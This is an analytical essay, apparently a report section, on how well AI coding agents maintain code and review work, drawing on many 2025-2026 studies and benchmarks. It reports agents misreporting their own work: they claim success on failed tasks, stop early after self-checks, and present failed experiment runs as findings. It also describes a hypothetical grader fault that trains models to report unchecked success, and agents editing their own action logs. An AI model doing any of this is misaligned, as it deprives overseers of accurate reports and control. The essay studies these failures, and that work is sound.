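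A company can write down parts of its architecture as rules that a program can check. If only the billing code may decide who has access, the program can flag any other code that does so, but it can't catch problems that nobody has thought to write a rule for. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) points out that mature projects often record such rules only in guides for contributors, or not at all, so an agent has to infer them from the code. In the study, findings from an external checker helped cheaper models repair violations. Agents without the checker usually edited the code even when the change they were reviewing had no defect, so asking an agent to look for design problems without one may create unnecessary work.

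Erdil and colleagues argued that the maintainability of code is hard to grade in training, and Osmani adds that this is partly because an architecture's quality becomes clear only over months or years. Agents may therefore improve more slowly at design than at finding bugs, even if they can read more of the codebase than any person.

### Code quality after projects adopt agents

Several studies have followed real projects for months after they adopted AI tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared their changes over time with those of 1,380 similar projects that did not use Cursor. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code, but the gain disappeared after two months.

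The loss of quality lasted longer. Warnings from a program that looks for suspicious code rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 41%. He and his colleagues also found that projects slowed down after warnings and complexity increased, so the added complexity apparently did hinder later work.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu's *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied the same method to 518 projects that had started to receive pull requests from agents, mostly in mid-2025. Over about six months, warnings rose by roughly 18% and complexity by 39%. Projects that had not used AI tools before made 36% more commits (saved sets of changes). Projects that already used AI editors gained almost no speed, but their code still became more complex. The adopters already differed from the comparison projects in a few ways before adoption, so agents may not have caused the whole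 increase.

The share of duplicated lines barely changed, which is mildly reassuring. But this doesn't rule out the problem in the subscription example, because a tool that looks for repeated lines would probably miss one rule written in twenty different ways.

The increase also varied with how teams set up their agents. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the same projects and looked for files that set out the project's rules and conventions for agents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and still rose by 27% in those with them. The files may explain some of the difference, but teams that write them may also be more careful in general.

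Two other studies found little or no harm. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived Java and Python projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. All of the projects showed signs of agent use by 2026. "Code smells", which are patterns that often indicate poor design, were 7% less dense in 2026 than in 2021, and complexity and duplication had not changed significantly. The study had no comparison group of projects without agents, and agents may have written only a small part of the code in some of the projects.

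*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. Projects reverted 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by an agent called Devin, and 11.5% of those by people. They reverted the other three agents' pull requests about as often as people's, and none of the five agents' code needed more follow-up work per changed line than people's code. However, people may have given the agents easier tasks, and 90 days is a short time to judge a design. In the subscription example, the copies did no harm until the company changed the rule, and even then nobody would have reverted the original twenty changes.

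These findings may be compatible. Half of the projects in the Cursor study had three or fewer contributors, while Marchezan and colleagues chose established projects, whose maintainers may have been quicker to reject or tidy clumsy code. If that explains the difference, human control over design was still improving the agents' work. All five studies include code from models that companies have since replaced, and the Cursor study and Kraishan's cover no models newer than mid-2025.

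### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Maintainers can judge whether code fits the project around it, which tests can't check. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench issues, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR scored models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

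Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They gave three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests missed all of these faults, including some that users would have noticed.

Later models would probably do better than this figure suggests. METR tested models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all from 2025 or earlier, and code quality had already clearly improved between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write code that maintainers would accept.

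The experiment also provides more evidence about conventions than about architecture. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for a lasting design decision, and the maintainers judged each patch separately. It still shows that a high score on automated tests can hide problems that experienced maintainers consider serious enough to block a change.

### Agents that extend their own code

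Most benchmarks don't require an agent to build on its own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does, in 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a program that searches Python files for text. In later stages, it has to extend the program to handle other programming languages, search by the structure of the code, and make automatic repairs. The agent has to rework much of its first version if it wrote that version only for Python, rather than keeping the language-specific parts separate so that it could add to them.

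The agent sees a description of what the program must do at the current stage, but not the tests or later stages. It starts each stage with its earlier code and no memory of writing it. No agent in the study completed all the stages of any problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at only 14.8% of the stages. This standard is strict, because one uncorrected mistake makes the agent fail every later stage.

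Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far complexity had piled up in a few functions, the named blocks from which programmers build a program. They call this erosion. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = number of separate paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has six small functions with a mass of 20 each, and one large function with 12 paths and 100 lines, which has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120. The total mass is 240, so erosion is 50%. If an agent adds the next feature to the large function, bringing it to 20 paths and 144 lines, that function's mass doubles to 240 and erosion rises to 67%. If the agent instead writes the feature as three more small functions with a mass of 20 each, erosion falls to 40%.

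Agents tended to squeeze new code into existing functions. Erosion increased in 77% of their runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written Python projects, and averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in the human projects. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, repeating nearly the same code for each of seven options. However, the human projects had maintainers who could clean up the code over the years, while the agents' basic instructions were only to solve the problem and keep track of outside components.

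Instructions to avoid bloated code cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, below the human average. But the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage, despite good structure at the start.

The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, includes newer models, and the table below gives their results. These models ran at a higher effort setting than the older ones. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a known pattern of wasteful code.

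| Model | Stages with every test passed | Stages with all new tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 27.6% | 50% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 56% | 16% |

Newer models write much less redundant code, and GPT-6 Astra's redundancy rate is slightly below the human average of 19%, if Snorkel AI scored human and model code the same way. The models have improved far less at keeping complexity spread out. At medium effort, erosion was about 70% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The list does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the strongest public models may do better.

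*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine frontier models on larger tasks. Each of its 69 tasks is a series of 5 to 15 requests, and the agent has two to four hours to complete each request. In one task, the agent writes a program that runs code in the language Lua, then updates it for each of four later versions of the language. One of those versions introduces a separate type for whole numbers, which may force the agent to revise an early decision about how to store numbers.

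Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting every step right in 18.5% of its attempts. On 38 of the 69 tasks, no model got every step right. An agent can score this low even if it is likely to pass each step. With an 81% chance of passing each one, it would complete an eight-step task only about 18.5% of the time. Some steps were also very demanding, requiring code that ran faster than the benchmark's own solution. But agents that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. A company that relied on those reports would have built the next step on faulty code.

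Current models are much better at building new software than at maintaining it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), which asks agents to build web applications from scratch. Building and maintenance tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a company that judged agents by their first version of a product could easily overestimate how well they would maintain it.

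### Whether the design is what holds agents back

Neither SlopCodeBench nor Multi-step SWE can separate bad design from ordinary mistakes, and their later steps may simply be harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found a way to separate them. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and gave agents the second and third changes twice, with the same tests each time. In one run the agent started from the human developers' earlier work, and in the other from its own.

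Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew to 14 points when all the tests from earlier changes also had to pass. Most of this gap came from faults the agents had already introduced. Two thirds of the agent-written starting points failed earlier tests, and agents got every test to pass in only 1.9% of the tasks that began from one of these. When the agents' code passed all earlier tests and the next task still needed doing, they did as well with their own code as with the developers'.

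This is the best evidence for the view that design matters less to agents than to people. If the result holds more widely, a company should worry about broken behaviour, which tests can catch, before untidy code. However, the study may have been too short to detect poor architecture. The developers' versions of the changes had a median length of 17 lines, and half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python. Each sequence had only three changes, whereas the subscription rule had twenty copies before it caused trouble.

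### Systems that grew with little human reading

Osmani describes a longer experiment at the start-up HumanLayer, where co-founder Dex Horthy's team ran a fully automated software factory on its own product for about four months without anyone looking at the code. It ended in a failure that took painstaking manual debugging to trace. Osmani warns that in factories like this, tests can keep passing while the code deteriorates, so problems appear late and with little warning. This is one team's experience, and Horthy's rule of thumb that agents lose track of their task after about twenty steps may already be out of date.

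*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. It describes EvoX Genesis, a system in which manager agents divide up the work and other agents carry it out, over more than a thousand short sessions. Its projects included a compiler. Each part of the codebase had a written contract that gave later agents the context they needed, and the system repeatedly checked that the software still worked. Those checks don't measure design directly, but the code must have remained possible to change for agents to keep extending it that long. The researchers, rather than the agents, designed this way of working.

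Claude Code is probably better evidence about commercial software, since it has many users and Claude writes most of its code. Its team sped up over the summer of 2026 without reverting a larger share of its changes, so the architecture evidently still allows fast change. But people review every change to the most critical parts, and it is unclear what would have happened without that review.

Adam Wolff, who works on Claude Code, gave a talk called *Engineering at AI Speed* at a software conference in 2025. According to the talk's summary, the bottleneck had moved from writing code to making architectural decisions. Wolff also considered it vital to quickly "unship", or remove, features that don't work out. Osmani wants people to settle the design before an agent starts, because an engineer can correct a bad decision in a 200-line plan much faster than in 2,000 lines of finished code.

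Osmani has found it hard to keep up even with his own projects. He merged an agent-written feature for marking favourites after its tests passed. When he wanted to adjust how an icon responded to a tap a few days later, he could not explain how the feature worked and had to go through it step by step. This is a small example of the loss of understanding Naur warned about, and an engineer who no longer understands a feature will struggle to judge the design around it.

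### The argument from cheap rewriting

People who expect agents to take over design can accept most of this evidence but interpret it differently. Engineers have traditionally valued good architecture because code takes a lot of work to change. If an agent can replace twenty copies of a rule with one in an hour, or rebuild a whole component overnight, a company can tolerate a poor design until it causes trouble. Designing carefully for changes that may never come could even be wasteful.

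This argument works well when the problem is known and the tests are good. Osmani describes a nightly job of Horthy's in which an agent finds one example of a specific bad pattern that a person has chosen, fixes it and opens a small pull request. The codebase gets slightly better every day. The agent does nearly all of the repair, and an engineer can read each change in a minute.

The cost of a rewrite also includes the damage from anything it breaks. Suppose an engineer could keep a component well designed by spending an extra hour on each of twenty changes, which at $100 an hour comes to $2,000. An agent could instead rebuild the component later for $200. If the rebuild has a 5% chance of losing some behaviour that no test covers, and such a loss costs $50,000 on average, the expected cost of rebuilding is $200 + $2,500 = $2,700, so careful design is cheaper. If better tests reduce the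 chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to $700, and rebuilding is much cheaper. These figures are invented, but they suggest that companies with excellent tests can put less effort into design.

Agents can't yet rebuild large systems reliably enough to make that risk small in general. Thirteen tasks in *Multi-step SWE* involve moving an old application through several versions of the software it depends on without changing its behaviour, which is close to what a company would need from a rewrite. Zeng and colleagues' overall results suggest that even the best models usually get at least one step wrong in a long series. Agents also don't choose to rewrite as often as the argument assumes. In *SlopCodeBench*, the share of the program they changed at each stage fell from 97% early on to 30% towards the end, partly because the programs had grown, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled.

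Somebody also has to know what the new version should do. If the company has moved to 30 days but three of the twenty copies still allow 14, an agent can't tell from the code whether the difference is a mistake or a promise to particular customers. If the agent notices the difference, it can ask, but somebody has to remember the reason.

Some decisions would be hard to reverse even if rewriting code took no effort. A company that deletes customers' old payment records to save space can't rebuild them later. If it lets customers connect their own programs to its product, it can't change that connection without breaking those programs, even though it can rewrite everything behind it. People therefore have the most reason to review decisions about stored data and outside connections before an agent starts.

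## Whether checking ability carries over from code to other work

The claim that agents able to oversee code could also oversee other work assumes that skill at checking carries over. But a code reviewer can run the code and see what it does, while a claims supervisor at an insurer can't test a decision that way. If agents oversee code well mainly because software is easy to check, their success is weak evidence that they could oversee insurance claims.

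### What makes code easy to check

Because code runs, a reviewer can often rely on what it does instead of on somebody's opinion. An engineer who doubts that the new GitHub button works can press it. Once someone has written a test for the button, an agent can repeat it after every edit with almost no effort. Code also has unusually complete records. A codebase contains the whole program and its earlier versions, so a new agent session can read most of what an experienced colleague would look up. If a fault gets through, the company can often revert the change the same day.

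These conditions make any reviewer more effective. As an invented example, suppose a batch of work contains 100 faults and the reviewer catches 75% of those that reach it. In software, tests might remove 60 faults before the review. The reviewer would catch 30 of the other 40, and quick reverts might prevent serious harm from eight of the last ten, leaving two that do lasting damage. In a field with no tests and no way to undo mistakes, the same reviewer would miss 25 faults, and all of them might do lasting damage. An agent could therefore be good enough for code and far from good enough elsewhere, even if it found errors equally well in both.

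Some parts of code oversight, such as judging architecture, don't meet these conditions either. Whether agents can check other kinds of work is therefore better predicted by how well they do these parts than by how many bugs they find.

### Proofs, tax returns, legal briefs and hiring decisions

Other kinds of work meet the same conditions to very different degrees:

| Task | Can a machine run it? | Are repeated tests cheap? | Are the records complete? | Can people undo mistakes? |
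|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Yes, in a formal language | Yes | Nearly | Usually |
| Tax return | Only the calculations | Only for the calculations | Often not | Usually, sometimes with a penalty |
| Legal brief | Only details such as citations | No | The law mostly, the facts often not | Often not |
| Hiring decision | No | No | No | Only at a high cost |

Mathematical proofs are the closest to code in how they can be checked. If a mathematician writes a proof in a language that a proof checker can read, the program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. But most proofs are in ordinary prose, so someone has to translate them first. The translated statement may differ slightly from the theorem the mathematician intended, and the program will then accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

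A program can confirm that the totals on a tax return add up and that the salary matches the employer's figure. It can't tell whether a dinner was a business meeting, and an unrecorded cash payment leaves no inconsistency for it to find. Tax authorities examine only some returns, often long after filing, so a record of unchallenged returns doesn't prove that an accountant is careful.

A program can also confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist and that the quotations match. But it can't run the brief, as it could run code, to see whether the judge will accept the argument. The lawyer files the brief once, and losing doesn't show that it was badly written, since the client may have had a hopeless case. If the lawyer left out a good argument, a higher court may refuse to hear that argument on appeal.

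Hiring meets none of the conditions. Suppose an agent reads 200 applications and picks five people to interview, and the company hires one who does well. The agent looks successful even if it rejected the ten best applicants, because they take jobs elsewhere and the company never finds out how they would have done. In code review, by contrast, a missed fault often causes trouble that somebody eventually notices.

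Companies would therefore find it harder to tell whether agents were good at these tasks, and AI developers would find it harder to train agents to do them. The agents could still be good at them.

### The argument from verifiability

Many people who build AI expect it to take over work roughly in order of how easy the results are to check. Their reason is that reinforcement learning depends on graded attempts. A model can learn from millions of attempts if a program can grade each one in a second, but from very few if grading each one takes a year.

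The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. It holds that training an AI to do a task is easier the more verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Somebody can check a solution within seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
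- It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check. Some essays take longer to fact-check than to write. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that is healthy for most people would take years.

One of Wei's examples is less convincing. He says that engineers take years to write a website like Instagram but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photographs load but not whether the site leaks private messages. Work can seem easy to check because the checker looks only at the visible part.

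Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes him as saying "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". Traditional software automates what people can specify, whereas trained models automate what people can verify. Karpathy thinks this explains why models' abilities are so uneven. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* gives the example of models that excel at code and mathematics but give foolish advice about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash.

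Even some very optimistic forecasters make an exception for work that is hard to check. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who is 90% sure that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

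A novel and a Mars mission are hard to check for different reasons. People may never agree on whether a novel is good, and *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) leaves artistic work out of its analysis because such work has no objective standard. Whether a Mars mission arrives is a matter of fact, but the planners have to wait years to learn the result. Hiring is more like the mission, since an employer will usually find out whether the new employee can do the job.

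The argument from verifiability weakens the extension claim. If AI masters easily checked work first, we should expect it to succeed at code whether or not it succeeds at hiring. But an AI agent could do the checking instead of a simple program. If an agent could reliably tell good legal briefs from bad ones, developers could use its judgments to train other agents to write briefs. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, such as by writing thorough test cases.

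An agent with good judgment outside software would be much more valuable than another agent that writes good code, because it could make it possible to train agents in whole new fields. If its judgment were poor, the agents it trained would learn to produce work it rates highly instead of good work. The argument from verifiability isn't enough to determine which outcome is more likely.

### An economic model of checking

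In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model how the difficulty of checking AI's work affects the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) They argue that AI's main limit will soon be how much of its work people can verify, because automating tasks keeps getting cheaper while human time stays scarce.

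The model gives each task two costs, which in words are:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × (public knowledge + private data))

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

Doubling the available computing power halves the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the work doesn't fall comparably. The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work is right. It can be milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports, or years for an investment in a start-up. More experience helps because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it.

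Experienced people also cost more, and their pay may rise faster than their speed. Suppose a senior lawyer checks a brief in a quarter of the time a junior lawyer needs but charges eight times as much per hour. The senior lawyer's check then costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect this to make checking especially expensive in the fields where expertise matters most.

A company automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the work when verification costs less than its budget for that task, which depends on how much is at stake. The two tests divide all work into four zones:

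| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. Agents can do 70 of them for less than a person's wage, and people can afford to check 50. In the model, these shares are agent measurability (0.70) and human measurability (0.50), and the difference of 0.20 is the "measurability gap". If 40 tasks are in both groups, the "verifiable share" is 0.40. Agents could then do another 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check. The measurability gap is 0.20 rather than 0.30 because it subtracts the 10 tasks that people can afford to check but agents can't do cheaply.

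Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use agents for many of those 30 tasks anyway, because each company keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. They expect experts to keep checking work where failure is expensive for the company, as in healthcare and finance. By that reasoning, companies are likely to use unchecked agents in hiring. Applicants rarely learn why an employer rejected them, so a bad decision costs the company little, and it has little reason to pay for checking.

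The model depends on some strong assumptions. One is that agents' unverified work produces no value, yet a correct tax return is still correct if nobody checked it. Another is that the cost of checking is proportional to the delay before a decision proves right or wrong. A decision that takes 180 days to prove right or wrong therefore costs 180 times as much to verify as one that takes a day, even if reading each takes the same ten minutes. Catalini and colleagues justify this by counting the risk that the checker bears while waiting, which is real but need not grow in proportion to the delay.

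Part of the conclusion is also true by definition. If a machine can measure the result of a check, such as whether code passes a test, the model counts that check as execution rather than human verification. Automation therefore can't make verification cheap, because verification includes only the checks left for people. The definition doesn't determine how much verification will remain.

### What happens if agents check too

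Catalini and colleagues consider the replacement claim, that agents can do the checking. In their model, a company uses a human check or an AI check, whichever is cheaper, and the AI check gets cheaper as computing power grows. With enough computing power, the company can afford to have agents check everything, and the gap seems to close.

If the agents that do the work and the agents that check it share weaknesses, the company records more and more of its output as verified while the true quality falls. The paper calls this an illusion and models it with a number that multiplies the rate at which agents drift away from what people want. It assumes that this number is much larger than one.

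They don't measure this number, and the research on code suggests that it could vary widely. Frontier models shared many of their errors in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but even partly independent reviewers catch some faults the author missed. Checking by agents could leave far fewer faults than no checking, but still more than the company's records suggest.

A company can also have people test the AI checker when they don't have time to check all the work themselves. Suppose agents prepare 10,000 tax returns a week and people can examine only 500. Without an AI checker, 95% of the returns go out unexamined. If an agent checks them all, people can examine a random 500 of those it approves. Finding faults in five would suggest that about 1% of the approved returns are faulty, plausibly between roughly 0.3% and 2.3%. If the company grew to 100,000 returns a week, a random sample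 of 500 approved returns would still give almost as precise an estimate.

Catalini and colleagues agree that companies will have to use sampling, but they treat it as a loss of verification. The example suggests that human time limits how well a company knows its checker's reliability more than how much work the company can check. Scarce human time therefore need not cap useful output, at least for work where an examiner can establish the truth quickly.

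Sampling fails when it takes years to learn whether a decision was right. A company that sampled 500 hiring decisions would have to wait to see how the new employees did, and would probably have replaced the agent's model several times by then. Sampling is also likely to miss rare disasters. If one tax return in 100,000 contains a ruinous mistake, a sample of 500 has about a 0.5% chance of including one. Catalini and colleagues are right to worry about such work, although the main obstacle is slow or rare feedback, not a shortage of people.

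### Fields with a mechanical checker

Mathematics shows what agents can do when checking takes almost no effort. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic used its new Claude model to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem says that no three positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles first proved it in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it.

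A person can trust the new proof without reading it, as long as they trust the proof checker and confirm that the formal statement is Fermat's theorem. That statement is short enough to read in a minute. Specialists would need weeks to check the same proof in prose.

This result supports the argument from verifiability more than it supports the extension claim. It shows that an agent can do extraordinary work when something else reliably rejects its mistakes. The proof checker that rejected them is an ordinary program with no judgment, so the result doesn't show that the agent itself is good at telling correct work from incorrect work. A tax adviser has no such program for deciding whether an expense is reasonable, and couldn't define "reasonable" as precisely as a mathematician can state Fermat's equation.

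A model can also do better in one field than in another even when work in both is easy to check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part but scored 164 on the software part, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The differences are small, but they suggest that skill in one field shouldn't be treated as a measure of skill in another.

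Some work that seems to require judgment also becomes manageable once people agree on a measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. For each one, the agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, measured the result on public benchmarks, and used the scores to improve the method.

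The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had held back, in longer simulated conversations, and on larger models, which suggests they weren't just tricks that raised the scores without improving behaviour.

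Choosing a research direction usually depends on taste, and here agents apparently did it better than experts. But people had already decided which behaviours were bad and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly for that reason, and contrasted them with tasks where people could miss an agent's errors because their own judgment is flawed.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

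Much office work has no agreed measure of quality, so somebody has to judge it. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The graders broke down the standard they would apply to an employee into a list of requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

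In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

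One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows the difference between running work and checking it. The model had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A simple test of the code would probably have passed because the program ran, but a good supervisor would have wondered why so many answers were missing.

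Epoch published a second round in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A company choosing between them by benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

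In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference matters most for whether checking ability carries over from code to other work, because choosing the better of two pieces of work is a basic part of supervision. An agent that can't do this reliably will approve its own weak drafts and may also make good human drafts worse by changing them.

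Making models more capable may not be enough to stop them from favoring their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce this preference.

Epoch's tests are small, and they measure one organisation's standards, including a house style that a new employee might also need time to learn. They also show fast progress. Two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor. By October, Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. If the October and November scores are comparable, the best average rose by 17 points. The results are good evidence that agents could not yet supervise this kind of work in autumn 2026, but poor evidence that they will still be unable to in 2028.

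### Other office work

Larger tests of office work have found similar results, though they mostly measure how well agents do tasks, not how well they check them. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, covers tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. When the benchmark came out, the best models' work was already approaching the experts' in quality. Agents can therefore produce good work in many fields where no program can grade it.

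AI agents do much worse on whole freelance projects. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, such as an architectural design or an animation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark began. Newer models may do better.

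These low scores fit the view that hard-to-check work will be automated later. A simpler explanation could be that many of the projects involve 3D models, video or sound, which agents may handle less well than text. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would therefore mean that people could delegate more of their work, as programmers now do, but not that agents could do the whole job.

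More direct evidence about checking comes from Zapier, which sells automation software and runs AutomationBench, a test of office workflows that span several applications. An agent passes only if every required change is correct at the end. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis of how often three models reported finishing tasks they had failed. Claude Opus did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

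Suppose a manager gives an agent 100 tasks, and it fails 40 of them but reports success on 84% of those failures. The manager gets about 34 false reports of success. Even if the agent also correctly reports success on the other 60 tasks, about 36% of its success reports are false. The 40% failure rate is invented, and the models in the analysis are no longer the newest.

Zeng and colleagues saw the same habit in long programming tasks, which is some evidence that agents' weaknesses carry over between fields, whether or not their strengths do. This may also support the extension claim, because training agents to check their code properly might improve their office work too.

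Researchers could test more directly whether checking ability carries over by repeating OpenAI's early code experiment with other work. They would plant errors in tax returns and legal briefs, then compare the number of errors agents found with the number professionals found. Tax returns suit this test because the researchers would know the correct figures. For a hiring decision, they could plant a false date in an application, but they couldn't be sure which applicant was the wrong choice.

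Agents could match the people who check such work now without being perfect. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Some decisions had more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

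If each decision had two options and the agent had no influence, the analysts would have chosen the option it favoured about half the time. Because that option was random, they can't simply have been following better evidence. Their choices weren't necessarily wrong, since more than one answer was reasonable. People kept the final decision in this experiment, as they do in most plans for using agents in professional work, but the agent still strongly influenced their choices.

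## What agent review means for the code that builds AI

An AI company uses ordinary software to train its models, test them and control what they can access. If agents miss a fault when reviewing this software, it can affect more than one product, because the software shapes the next models, which will also write and review code.

### How one fault can reach later models

Suppose an agent edits the program that grades coding attempts in reinforcement learning. By mistake, the new version gives full marks to any answer that ends with the claim that all tests passed, whether or not they ran. A new model then makes millions of attempts, and training strengthens its habit of reporting success without checking. The company uses that model to write and review code, including the code for later graders.

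An engineer who finds the mistake can revert it in minutes, but reverting it doesn't remove the habit from the model. The company has to retrain the model and decide which of its earlier approvals to trust. By contrast, when an agent dropped the sign-in button, the error didn't affect the agents that would later look for it.

Faults in testing and security code can do similar damage. If a safety test skips a tenth of its cases, the company may release a model it would otherwise have held back. A wrong permission might let an agent edit the logs of its own actions. Different models already miss many of the same faults, and a fault in training could give the author and reviewer another shared weakness.

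Most faults in an AI company's code carry no such risk. A bug on the billing page doesn't affect the next model, and many training bugs make a model visibly worse, so engineers look for the cause. The dangerous faults leave the model's scores unchanged or raise them, as the faulty grader would.

### How much of the work Claude does

In the October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* reports that the company could attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into production in May to Claude. The company considers the May figure conservative because its records have gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines.

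Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more before September, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. "Code contributions" may also differ from merged lines, so part of the apparent rise since May could come from counting differently.

Scripts matter more in AI research than in most software. A researcher might run a script once to test whether a training method makes a model more honest, and never merge it. Review before merging would miss that script, even though the company could use its result to decide how to train its next model. GPT-6 Astra's flawed experiment at Epoch AI was this kind of work.

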